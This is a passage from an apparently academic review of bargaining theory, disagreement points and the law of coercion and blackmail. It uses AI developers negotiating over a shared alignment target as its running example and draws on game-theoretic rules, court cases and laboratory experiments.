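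How people would fare in someone's absence is a factual question, but Gauthier used the comparison to work out which rights people bring to the bargain, so his baseline is moralized. Lehning finds it odd that a theory of morals by agreement starts from rights that nobody has agreed to, and suggests that people should first bargain over those rights. But that earlier bargain would need a fallback too, and threats could influence it in the same way.

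### Counting only what a party would do for its own sake

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes a rule that counts a fallback only if it is an equilibrium, without reference to rights. In an equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself given what the other is doing. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, a party may choose a fallback it would regret if the talks failed, because it expects the other side to give in. Both rules split the gains from agreement evenly.

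Sabotage at a loss fails this test because, if talks had already broken down, A would rather have 20 than 15 and would leave B alone. The fallbacks therefore stay at 20 each, and A gets 50. A would still build the rival system, which is worth 40 to it, so that option passes and A gets 60. The test is close to Nozick's distinction between warnings and threats. It also explains why few people feel extorted by a bank that will repossess their house if they stop paying the mortgage. The bank would take the house to recover its money even if doing so had no effect on anyone else's behavior.

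But if sabotage benefits A directly, A will go ahead with it even after the talks have failed, because it prefers 25 to 20. This leaves B with 5. The rule counts the sabotage because A would do it for its own benefit, and the split is 60–40. The rule can therefore filter out harm that A would do only to gain leverage, but not harm that benefits A directly, however wrong that harm is.

This also gives A a reason to make sabotage profitable. A reader of Diffractor's post pointed out that parties could gain by changing their preferences before they bargain. A company can't easily do that, but it can change how much it earns from a given outcome. Suppose A bets money on B's failure. The original sabotage still costs B 25 units, but it now earns A 1 unit instead of costing it 5. The fallbacks become 21 for A and −5 for B, and A's share rises from 50 to 63.

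Diffractor says that the rule is incomplete because a game can have many equilibria and the rule doesn't specify which one to use. In the withheld data example, if A neither gains nor loses by supplying the data, supplying and withholding it are both best responses. B's fallback could then be 20, which gives A a share of 50, or 0, which gives A 60. If supplying the data leaves A even slightly worse off, A would stop out of self-interest, so the withdrawal counts.

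Diffractor would let the parties coordinate their fallbacks using a shared random signal, much as drivers use a traffic light. Computers can find these "correlated equilibria" much more easily than ordinary ones, but there are still many to choose from. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a group could get by itself, because that depends on whether everyone else is cooperating or fighting.

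Another reader, mentioned in the previous section, suggested that the fallback should be whatever would really happen. This is a serious objection to the rule, because people sometimes hurt each other at their own expense. If A would sabotage B out of anger, B's real fallback is −5, and a rule that puts it at 20 could recommend terms that A rejects. The reader proposed estimating the real fallback from evidence of negotiations that failed.

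Such evidence would show whether companies in A's position tend to retaliate, but it would partly reflect the rule those companies expected arbiters to apply. If past arbiters rewarded threats, companies would have had a reason to commit to carrying them out, and the evidence would include more sabotage. An arbiter who used that evidence to set B's fallback would then be rewarding threats again.

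### The ROSE value

A later proposal, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), keeps the idea that parties act for their own sake but gives a definite answer in games where they can pay each other. It is calculated as if a coin toss decided which party moves first. The first party commits to an action, and under the rule the other responds by doing whatever is best for itself. The first party can then pay the other just enough to do what is best for both of them combined, and keep the rest of the gain. Each party's ROSE value is its average result over the two possible orders.

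To write this as a formula, let A's extractable surplus be the most A can keep when it moves first. For each of A's actions, we take the highest total the parties could then reach and subtract the most that B could then get for itself. A's extractable surplus is the largest of these differences, and we find B's in the same way. Then:

A's ROSE value = (highest possible total + A's extractable surplus − B's extractable surplus) / 2

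The formula resembles the Nash split formula, but uses what each party can extract instead of its fallback. In the basic example, whoever moves first can offer the other side its fallback of 20 and keep 80, so each party averages 50. If A can build a rival system worth 40, B must offer A 40 when B moves first. A still gets 80 when A moves first, so its average rises to 60.

Now suppose A has a button that destroys 25 of B's units, whatever else either of them does. Pressing it reduces what B could get for itself, but it reduces the total by at least as much, so A can't extract more than before. The rule's inventor proved that giving every player buttons that destroy other players' utility, however powerful, never changes anyone's ROSE value.

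The proof covers only harm that A could do regardless of B's response, but A would carry out the sabotage in the table only if B refused a deal. When A moves first, it can demand all 100 units and commit to sabotage if B refuses. B prefers 0 to −5 and accepts. When B moves first, A gets its fallback of 20 and has no reason to sabotage B at a loss to itself. A's average across the two cases is 60, the same as under the Nash split.

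The ROSE value limits how much a party can gain by making a conditional threat. If sabotage reduced B's payoff by 85 units instead of 25, the Nash split would give A 90. The ROSE value would still give A 60, because A can get at most the full 100 when it moves first. If both parties can make threats like this, each gets everything when it moves first and nothing when it moves second, so the split returns to 50 each.

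### The baker's bread

The ROSE value can also take bargaining power away from people who aren't threatening anyone. In one critic's example, Bob is a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away earns him nothing, so Alice only has to pay him a cent to make handing it over the better choice. Under the Nash split, Bob would get half of what the bread is worth to her. The critic asked how an honest baker could make a profit under the ROSE value.

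Bob could phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he saves $1 by not baking, so Alice would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise $2.02 on the days when she does. These promises cover Bob's costs, but he still makes only a cent on average.

A publisher with a large archive is in much the same position as Bob after baking. It has already paid for the reporting, so if it gains nothing by keeping a developer out, the developer owes it almost nothing for access under the ROSE value. The publisher could do better with articles it hasn't written yet, because it can save their cost by refusing to write them. The ROSE value treats withholding and harm alike here, as Hale did, but it gives a party almost nothing for either.

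Bob does better if he can commit to throwing the bread away unless Alice pays the price he names. He can charge almost everything the bread is worth to her if he moves first, but gets almost nothing if he moves second, so on average he gets half if he is equally likely to move first or second. The ROSE value also splits the gain evenly when two people negotiate over a price, so a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer sells for $9.

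But Bob's commitment has the same form as A's commitment to sabotage B unless B gives in. Either both Bob and A gain from their commitments or neither does, depending on whether the model includes commitments of this form. To ensure that Bob is paid for his bread but A gets nothing for its threat, we would have to add that the bread belongs to Bob and B's servers belong to B.

### Boundaries as a source of fallbacks

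Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, suggests that this kind of line may often already exist in the world. He uses "boundary" to mean something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. He thinks boundaries could supply the disagreement point, since the standard utility axioms don't specify which outcome should count as zero for each party.

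Critch also points out that a fallback is fixed only if something protects it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, the other side might call the police instead of leaving, and the person who made the threat then gets much less than their usual fallback. Norms against attacking people or interfering with what they do in private give many people a stable option to "go home and do your own thing."

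To find the fallbacks in a particular case, Critch would ask three questions in order:

1. Does a strong physical boundary already separate the parties?
2. If not, does a social convention protect one?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which side they would be on?

A strong enough firewall stops A from sabotaging B, and if B's firewall is too weak, laws and norms against breaking into other people's computers still protect B. Either way, B's fallback is 20 and A gets 50, whether the sabotage would have cost A 5 units or earned it 5. This is an advantage over Diffractor's rule, which counts sabotage that profits A. A gets 60 if its alternative is building a rival system, because it can do that inside its own boundary. It would usually get 60 for withholding data as well, since it can keep its data to itself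 without leaving that boundary.

The physical boundaries and the existence of a convention are matters of fact. The third question introduces a moralized baseline, because the answer depends on what would be fair to people who didn't know their own position. Relying on conventions isn't neutral either, since an arbiter who does so accepts whatever distribution of property they protect, as Hale would have pointed out.

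Boundaries are less useful for settling a bargain when the parties disagree about where those boundaries lie. Critch observes that wars between states are almost entirely about violating existing boundaries and deciding on new ones. Developers who have already trained a system together may have a similar problem. Their staff, data and model weights may be so mixed together that neither can leave with its own share. They would then have to agree on who owns what before either had anything of its own to fall back on.

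### When moral theories bargain

Moral theories have no outside option to return to if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the theories as if they were bargaining over what to do. Each theory has bargaining power in proportion to the person's confidence in it. A designer who used Lloyd's approach to bargain on behalf of the moral views in a society would face the same question of what the fallback should be.

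Because the bargaining is only a metaphor, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories disagreed. We can only choose a disagreement point and see whether it leads to sensible decisions. They suggest several:

- **The anti-utopia point.** Each theory gets the worst result that any available option would give it, even if no single option is that bad for all of them.
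- **The random dictator point.** A lottery picks one theory, with chances that match the person's confidence in each, and the person does what that theory ranks highest.
- **A point from outside the theories.** This might be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

Random dictatorship makes threats useless in the 100-unit example. Two equally weighted theories would each have a 50% chance of taking everything, which is worth 50 to each, and neither gains from being able to hurt the other. The rule also ignores legitimate outside options, such as the rival system. This is harmless for moral theories, which can't leave, but a company with a rival system worth 60 would refuse to settle for 50.

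The anti-utopia point depends on which options we include. If we count every option, A's worst result is 0 (B takes everything) and B's worst is −5 (sabotage at a loss). The Nash split then gives A 52.5, so the mere possibility of sabotage has helped A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider counting only Pareto optimal options, which excludes sabotage and gives a 50–50 split.

In the simplest cases, the choice between these points makes no difference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two theories disagree about two options and the fallback is the anti-utopia point, Nash's rule gives the same result as the random dictator. Bargaining makes more difference when there is a good compromise. In one of their examples, the first option is worth 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, the second is the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 under both. If the person is equally confident in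 the theories, the random dictator's expected value is only 0.5 under each, so the compromise is better under both. With the anti-utopia point as the fallback, Nash's rule selects the compromise whenever the person's confidence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

None of the suggested points requires a view about what each theory deserves, but choosing between them involves a judgment about which results are acceptable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining.

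### Giving in some of the time

An arbiter or designer could apply any of these rules, but B may have to face A alone, after A has already committed to sabotage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages others to extort you too, whereas a successful ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you. This gives B a reason to refuse, but if A would carry out its threat, a policy of always refusing could do great harm.

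The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a policy between these extremes, in which you give in often, but not quite often enough for the threat to benefit the person making it. His example is a game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose the sum is $10 and you think an even split is fair. If the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer you half. If the offer is $1, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

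A published version of Chicken applies the same idea to threats. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. If the other driver instead commits to going straight, you swerve about 97% of the time. The other driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. You expect about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from a crash.

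Suppose that A demands 60 of the 100 units and has bound itself to sabotage B, at a loss to itself, if B refuses. A gets 60 if B gives in and 15 if B doesn't. If B gives in just under 78% of the time, A expects slightly less than 50 and would have been better off without the threat. B expects about 30.

Yudkowsky's policy relies on a moralized baseline because it depends on a view about what is fair, and it doesn't determine which fallbacks B should count. If B accepts that a rival system worth 40 entitles A to 60, B agrees every time. If B thinks the rival system shouldn't count, B agrees less than half the time, and about half of the negotiations fail even though nobody has made a threat. Under this policy, small disagreements about fairness waste little, but large ones can still destroy much of what the parties had to share.

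B also needs to know roughly what A stands to gain. Under one version of the policy, B refuses any threat from someone whose payoffs B doesn't know. Critics replied that drivers have to swerve for a boulder in the road, because refusing to swerve won't deter a boulder. People who want to make threats could therefore gain by appearing impossible to deter. For example, a company might send a representative who has no authority to change its demands.

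Another objection is that A can use the same reasoning. B's policy deters A only if A learns about it and adapts, but A could just as well adopt a fixed policy of making threats and wait for B to adapt. Once A has committed, B gets 40 by giving in and only about 30 on average by following its policy. B's occasional refusals are then also commitments that lower B's own payoff, and they can deter the threat only if A finds them credible.

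## When the law condemns a threat to do something lawful

A party that has given in to a threat can sometimes ask a court to undo the agreement. The case is fairly simple if the threatened act was unlawful, as sabotage usually is. It is harder if the other party threatened only something it had a legal right to do, such as ending a supply contract, closing a factory or publishing something it knows. Courts usually allow such threats in bargaining, and they have had to explain why they sometimes don't.

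### The airline and the travel agent

English lawyers call this problem lawful act duress. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was an agent that sold almost only plane tickets to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one flying the route. By 2012 several agents were claiming unpaid commission from the airline. That September the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement in October, both of which its contract allowed. It offered new terms but refused to let a Times Travel director take the draft away to get legal advice. Times Travel would otherwise have gone out of business, so it accepted the terms and gave up any claim to the old commission.

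Times Travel later asked the courts to set the agreement aside. It had to show that the airline's pressure was illegitimate, that the pressure caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative. These requirements are close to Wertheimer's two-part test. Only the legitimacy of the pressure was in dispute. The judges all agreed that a threat of lawful action can be illegitimate. According to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers took part in the appeal, the judges declined to follow suggestions from other common-law countries that only unlawful acts can amount to duress, partly because blackmail is a crime even when the blackmailer threatens something lawful. They also agreed that Times Travel should lose, but gave different reasons.

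Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found that English courts had granted relief in two kinds of case. In one, someone threatens to use what they know about a crime committed by the other party or someone close to that party. In the other, a party facing a civil claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position and make them drop the claim. He did not think cutting the tickets and giving notice was reprehensible in this sense. He added that English law has no general duty of good faith in making contracts and no general rule against unequal bargaining power, so courts will rarely find this kind of duress in business negotiations.

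Lord Burrows thought that if the threatened act is lawful, a court should ask whether the demand is justified. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin making the same point in 1937, that a person has to justify "not the threat, but the demand". Under Lord Burrows's test, a demand is unjustified if the party making it has both deliberately created or increased the other side's vulnerability and acted in bad faith. Bad faith means that the party doesn't genuinely believe in its own claim or in its defence to the claim it wants dropped. The trial judge had found that the airline honestly believed it owed nothing, so Times Travel lost on this test too.

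The disagreement would have mattered if the airline had known it owed the money. Times Travel might then have won under Lord Burrows's test, but Lord Hodge, for the majority of the UK Supreme Court, said its claim would still have failed. The majority required more than bad faith, and a commentary on JD Supra lists breach of duty, misleading conduct and unconscionable conduct as examples.

Neither approach would help a developer much in bargaining over an alignment target. The bad-faith test applies to claims that already exist, such as a debt. A company that asks for more weight for its values usually doesn't claim to be owed it, so a court would have no belief to examine for honesty. Suppose A supplies data to B under a contract that A may end at any time, and A threatens to end the contract unless B concedes. An English court would probably let the resulting agreement stand, and A would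 keep the 10 extra units from the earlier example. B would have a better case if A had used underhand means to make B dependent on A. Zimmerman made a similar distinction when he asked how the owner of the penicillin had become a monopolist.

### Predictions about a factory closing

In 1969, the year Nozick published his example of an employer who says that the business will close if the staff choose a union, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar case, *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co*. It combined several disputes, including one at the Sinclair Company, which made wire products in Massachusetts. In 1965, 11 of the company's 14 skilled wire weavers signed cards asking a union to represent them. The company's president told the staff that a strike in 1952 had almost ruined the business, that another could close the plant, and that at their age they might not find other work. Two days before the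 vote, the company sent out a pamphlet with a cartoon of a grave for Sinclair among headstones for other firms that unions had supposedly destroyed. The union lost seven to six.

American labour law lets employers express opinions about unions but not threaten reprisals. The Supreme Court held that an employer may predict how a union would affect the business if the prediction rests on objective facts and describes probable consequences beyond the employer's control. A sincere belief that the plant will close is not enough. An employer may also announce a decision it has already made to close if the union wins. But an employer that implies it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, is making a threat.

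Sinclair failed this test. The union hadn't made any demands yet, so the company had no basis for assuming that the union would have to strike. The company also admitted that it had no grounds for blaming unions for the other closures. The Court upheld an order requiring the company to bargain with the union despite the vote. Holding the election again might not have repaired the damage. The Court cited a study of elections in the early 1960s, in which unions won 29% of reruns after threats to close or move a plant, compared with 75% after threats to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union.

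Nozick distinguished a warning from a threat by what the employer would really do. The Court also considered what the employees would understand, because people who depend on an employer for their living are quick to notice a hint. A threat and a warning can use the same words, so the Court's test requires the speaker to produce evidence. Under a similar rule, a developer that said its engineers would resign over a proposed target would need to show that the resignations were likely and that it couldn't prevent them. The reasoning applies less well to two large developers that don't depend on each other, since either could ask the other for evidence or ignore the claim.

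The permission to announce a decision already made comes from a 1965 U.S. Supreme Court case about a textile mill in South Carolina. The mill's president, Roger Milliken, had moved to shut it down after a union narrowly won an election there. The Court held that an employer may close its entire business even out of spite, since it has nothing more to gain from workers it no longer employs. But closing one plant is unlawful if the owner does it to discourage unions at its other plants and could have foreseen that effect. The Court added that its ruling gave employers no right to threaten a closure to influence their staff.

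These rules give an advantage to employers that commit in advance. An employer breaks the law by hinting that it might close, but if its board has already resolved to close if the union wins, it is allowed to say so. It might then never have to close, because the staff vote no. Nash's bargainers gain their advantage in the same way. The Court saw the loophole but thought a successful company was unlikely to risk having its bluff called. That may be true of factory owners, who would have to destroy their own business. The argument is less reassuring for the agents in DiGiovanni's model, which may be able to commit to harmful threats that would do them much less damage to carry out.

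### The puzzle of blackmail

A factory owner who may close a business but may not threaten to is in a similar position to a blackmailer. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, starts from the ordinary rule that people may threaten to do what they may do, and may not threaten to do what they may not. The rule has exceptions in both directions:

| | Threatening it is permissible | Threatening it is wrong |
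|---|---|---|
| **Doing it is permissible** | Ordinary bargaining | Blackmail |
| **Doing it is wrong** | Perhaps nuclear deterrence | Extortion |

In the standard case of blackmail, B finds out that H is having an affair and threatens to tell H's wife unless H pays him $10,000. B is legally free to tell her or keep quiet, and people may normally sell their promises. Yet the demand is a crime, and most people think it is also immoral.

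One explanation Berman discusses, from Nozick's later book, applies directly to rival AI systems. Nozick imagined a neighbour who plans to put up a building you don't want next door. If the neighbour wants the building, paying them to drop the plan is a normal trade. Nozick called the exchange unproductive if the neighbour drew up the plan only to be paid to abandon it, because without the prospect of payment you would have had nothing to fear. A company that announces a rival system only to win a concession resembles the neighbour in the second case.

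Berman doubts that this is a good enough reason to outlaw an exchange, and points out that an unproductive exchange need not involve a threat. For example, you might buy biscuits for a colleague's daughter's fundraiser only to avoid looking mean, and wish nobody had asked.

In his own explanation, Berman treats the blackmailer's offer as evidence of what the blackmailer believes. He thinks anyone about to cause serious harm has a duty to consider carefully whether it is justified, and acts wrongly if they go ahead without reasonably believing that it is. If B believes he shouldn't tell H's wife, he is threatening to do wrong, and if he believes he should, he is offering to do wrong for money.

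Berman thinks B is probably making a wrongful threat. Deciding whether the wife ought to know takes hard thought, which people seldom give unless they intend to act on the answer. B has shown that he would sell his silence whatever the answer, so he has probably not thought it through. The size of his demand also suggests that he knows how much the disclosure would hurt. This evidence can mislead. A close friend of the wife might sincerely believe that she should know, and offer to keep quiet only to pay for their own child's urgent operation. Berman accepts that telling her would not be wrong in that case.

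Something similar could happen between AI developers. Suppose A has test results that embarrass B and will keep them secret if B gives A's values more weight. If the results reveal a danger to the public, A is offering to hide something it ought to disclose. If nobody needs to know them, A is threatening to humiliate B for no good reason.

A seller who demands a very high price for a rare baseball is different. The seller may keep the ball, and nothing about the offer suggests that the seller thinks otherwise. The same is true of sellers of most data. Berman also denies that a price is coercive just because the seller would otherwise have given the item away. Someone clearing out a garage can ask a collector for $100 for an old lawnmower they were about to dump, just as the baker can charge for bread that is already baked.

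Under blackmail law, it also matters whether the demand is related to the threat. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, gives a defence to someone who threatens to report a crime but honestly claims the money as compensation for the harm the crime caused. Berman finds this a hard case because the victim is offering to give up a prosecution in which the public has an interest. A threat to sue for the same money avoids this problem because the claim belongs to the victim. A developer whose partner had stolen its model weights could therefore threaten to sue for its losses. Threatening to report the theft unless the partner gave up its say over an unrelated system would be much closer to blackmail.

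Ordinary judgments seem to support part of Berman's account. Robinson (2013), in *Testing Competing Theories*, reports that people's intuitions fit the view that blackmail is wrong because of the blackmailer's bad faith or improper motives. This is evidence about why people condemn blackmail, but they could be mistaken. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks they sometimes are. He argues that the law misapplies the role of motive by punishing some people for wanting to cause harm even when they reasonably believe the harm is the lesser evil.

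### Anderson's objection

Berman relies on the principle that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to threaten to do it. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, agrees that the two often go together but denies that the wrongness of the act explains the wrongness of the threat. For example, a thief who announces a plan to pick your pocket has mostly helped you guard your wallet. Having your pocket picked may be about as bad as being hit, but a threat to hit you is much more serious than a threat to pick your pocket.

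Anderson's more important example compares two lies. One person falsely tells you that somebody else is going to attack you. Another falsely says, "I am going to attack you." The two lies may frighten you equally, but the second seems a different and graver wrong, and could be a criminal assault. Since neither speaker intends any violence, Anderson concludes that the speakers' plans can't explain the difference. The second speaker is using power over you, which may come from size or weapons, or from what similar people have done in the past. On this view, blackmail can be wrong even if revealing the secret would be fine, because the blackmailer exploits a power to hurt the victim.

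This is persuasive about bluffs, but power alone doesn't explain why some threats are acceptable. In White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017), a supervisor who wants a report by the end of the day may threaten to fire an employee who misses the deadline, but not to slash his tyres, even though he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for your stolen jewels unless you pay $1,000, but a police detective may not. Anderson could say that all these threats need a justification and that only some have one. But any convincing justification would have to mention that employers may dismiss people and may not damage their cars, so it would again depend on the moral status of the threatened act.

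White's own explanation is that a coercer wrongly makes the victim responsible for ensuring that the coercer behaves properly. This fits the sabotage example well, since B gives up 10 units to make sure A leaves its systems alone, which A should have been doing anyway. White also allows that a threat can wrongly shift responsibility even if the threatened act is permissible. His example is an author who threatens to destroy the only copy of their own book unless someone agrees to go on a date.

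### Treaties and trade pressure

International law has a much simpler rule for treaties. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The force has to be unlawful, so the rule uses a moralized baseline. During the negotiations, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to also cover economic and political pressure. Other governments feared that this would leave too many treaties open to challenge. The negotiators settled on a separate declaration that condemned such pressure but did not make the resulting treaties void.

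A country that signs a treaty to avoid losing its main export market can't use Article 52 to escape the treaty. If two governments were negotiating over a shared AI system, an agreement that one obtained by threatening to cut off the other's supply of chips would stand, but an agreement obtained by threatening to bomb the other's data centres would be void.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation adopted in 2023, defines coercion more broadly. It followed a dispute in which China restricted trade with Lithuania after Taiwan opened an office there under its own name. Under the regulation, a non-EU country engages in economic coercion if it applies or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes with their legitimate sovereign choices. The measure doesn't have to be unlawful in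 itself.

EU institutions decide whether a case qualifies by considering how severe the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and how far it intrudes on matters that Europeans are entitled to decide for themselves. They also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. A government that threatened to withhold AI chips unless the EU weakened its AI rules could easily fall within the definition.

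The wider definition has different consequences. Under Article 52, a treaty procured by the threat or use of force is void from the start. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can negotiate and then, as a last resort, respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts. No agreement becomes void, so a broad definition doesn't unsettle existing treaties. The instrument also lets the EU answer one threat with another, which may deter future pressure or worsen both sides' fallbacks.

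### Does the law have one idea of coercion?

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that the law has no reasonably definite idea of coercion, in general or in any particular area, and would manage better without one. In Nevada, threatening to break someone's phone can be criminal coercion. But a defendant who claims to have been coerced into a crime generally has to show an immediate threat of death or serious injury. A threat to destroy property can sometimes reduce the sentence but won't excuse the crime, and financial hardship, however severe, won't do either. Wright sees no good explanation for these differences. He also asks why a threat has to be immediate if it is credible and the victim can't avoid it.

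One reply is that courts are answering different questions. In *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, Berman (2002) observes, much as Wertheimer did, that people make claims about coercion for various moral and legal purposes. This explains why the standards should differ but not what each one should be, so Wright's complaint still has some force.

The withheld data example shows how far apart the doctrines are. Suppose that A is B's only supplier, has no duty to continue, and would happily do so if it weren't seeking a concession. None of these rules was written for such a case, but each suggests an answer:

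| Approach | Main question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful act duress (majority view) | Did A use reprehensible means to make B vulnerable? | No, so the agreement stands |
| The *Gissel* test | Is the loss of data beyond A's control, or already decided? | No, so A has made a threat |
| Berman on blackmail | Does A's offer suggest that A thinks stopping would be wrong? | No, so A is driving a hard bargain |
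| Article 52, if A and B were states | Did A use or threaten unlawful force? | No, so the treaty stands |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument, if B were the EU | Is A using trade pressure to change a sovereign choice? | Yes, if the pressure is serious enough |

Calling A's conduct coercive would not answer any of these questions, but several depend on facts that an arbiter could investigate without using that label: whether the data would stop anyway, why A wants to stop it, and how B came to depend on A. The arbiter could also ask whether A's demand is related to the data. Withholding the data is closely tied to the dispute if A wants a say in how the shared system handles it, but is only a source of pressure if A wants the system to promote A's political views. An English court would probably uphold both bargains, so an arbiter who wanted to treat them differently would need a stricter rule than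 contract law provides.

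## Experiments on outside options, threats and judgments of coercion

The effects of a rule about which fallbacks should count depend on how people and AI systems respond to fallbacks and threats. The formal models make definite predictions about these responses, and economists have been testing those predictions in laboratories since the 1980s.

### Whether a better fallback wins a better deal

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared two predictions about a bargainer who can leave and take something else. The conventional prediction, "split the difference", treats the outside option as the fallback in the Nash bargaining solution. The outside option principle holds that the option affects the deal only if its holder would otherwise leave. The principle predicted the actual deals better than splitting the difference did. A developer with a mediocre alternative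 may therefore gain little by mentioning it, at least if nothing outside the talks is likely to end them.

People also respond weakly to fallbacks that take effect automatically when talks fail. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain with a series of opponents over a sum of money. The two sides had unequal, randomly drawn fallbacks, which both knew. Changes in either side's fallback affected the deal only about half as much as the Nash split predicts. If AI developers behaved the same way, A's share in the earlier examples would rise from 50 to about 55 instead of the predicted 60, whether A could build a rival system worth 40 or sabotage B at a loss.

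Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this, since the effect was similar in early and late rounds. Small stakes don't seem to explain it either, because an earlier version of the paper reports the same pattern for two sums, one four times the other. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion can't account for the result, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

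*The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a later experiment in which participants earned their fallbacks. They still responded too little to their bargaining position, although people might be expected to respect an earned fallback more than one that comes from luck. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half the total, so that person would have been better off walking away than accepting an even split.

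Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that economists still disagree about the reason after more than half a century of work. Some researchers think the results broadly match the predictions of game theory, while others think concern for other people explains them better.

The experiments with random and earned fallbacks provide little evidence about threats, because nobody chose to make anyone else's fallback worse. People might respond the same way to an opponent's bad luck as to an opponent's good luck, yet resist someone who caused the bad luck on purpose. The Outside Option Game in Binmore, Proulx and colleagues' *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995) comes a little closer to testing threats, because one player can opt out for a fixed payment and leave the other with nothing. But the other player also gets nothing if the two players' claims are incompatible, so opting out does no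 more damage than a failure to agree.

A better test would compare two groups for which the Nash split is the same. In one group, a player would have a better alternative of their own, while in the other, the player could pay to damage the opponent's alternative. If the groups reached different deals, people would be distinguishing between outside options and threats, which Nash's formula does not do.

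With more than two parties, a better fallback can be a disadvantage. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, modelled a group that votes on how to divide a sum and may break up if it doesn't agree. Members with better fallbacks get more if everyone has to agree, but if fewer votes are enough, a better fallback can lower a member's expected payoff. This is partly because a member with a good alternative has to be offered a larger share, so the others may form a majority without it. A company with a strong rival system might therefore do well in a consortium where it has a veto and badly in one that decides by majority vote.

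### When people say that someone was forced

Defenders of moralized baselines often appeal to ordinary judgments about coercion. *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (Phillips and Knobe, 2009) tested whether those judgments depend on morality by asking people in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, about short stories.

The first story was adapted from Aristotle. A captain has to lighten his ship in a storm or it will sink. Half the participants read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the others read that he threw his wife overboard. In the second story, the chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug against the doctor's wishes. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and knows that the drug will cure her. In the other the doctor likes the patient and knows that the drug will kill her. Participants rated their agreement with a statement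 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree):

| Story | Participants | Statement | Average if the act was neutral or good | Average if the act was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 52 | He was forced to throw the cargo (or his wife) overboard | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Doctor | 56 | The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Doctor | 60 | The doctor did not really have the option of not prescribing it | 5.5 | 2.9 |

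The storm was equally dangerous and the chief gave the same order in both versions, but people were much less willing to say that someone was forced to act when the act was terrible. The samples were small and came from one place, though the differences were large.

These results fit the choice test in Wertheimer's moralized account, since an order from a superior may be a good enough reason to cure a patient you dislike, but not to kill one. They provide little evidence about his rights test, because Phillips and Knobe didn't vary whether anyone threatened to violate the person's rights, and nobody in the captain's story made a proposal. An experimenter could test the idea about rights by describing a company that threatens to cut off a partner's data, and telling only half the participants that a contract guarantees the supply.

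Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, found that the wording of the question also affects judgments of force. They recruited 120 people online and changed the story so that the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. Some participants judged whether the sailor was forced to do it, and others judged whether the captain forced him. When the sailor threw passengers overboard, people agreed more strongly that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced, even though the two statements describe the same event. This gap did not appear when the sailor threw cargo. Young and Phillips think people focus on the person the question is about, and then judge the amount of force in a way that supports blaming that person.

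Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this shows about the concept of force. Knobe argues in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand one another. If so, a moralized account may describe ordinary thought correctly. The rival view is that these abilities are not themselves moral and something else distorts people's answers. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* offers a third explanation, that the answers depend on which alternatives seem relevant. Refusing the chief's order is an obvious alternative when the order is to kill a patient, but it may hardly come to mind when the order is to cure one.

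All three explanations would cause trouble for an arbiter who relied on public opinion. Suppose a developer accepts a new alignment target under pressure from its partner. People who think the target is dangerous may say the developer could have refused, while people who like it may say the developer had no choice. Their answers would partly reflect what they think of the target, which is what the parties were bargaining over.

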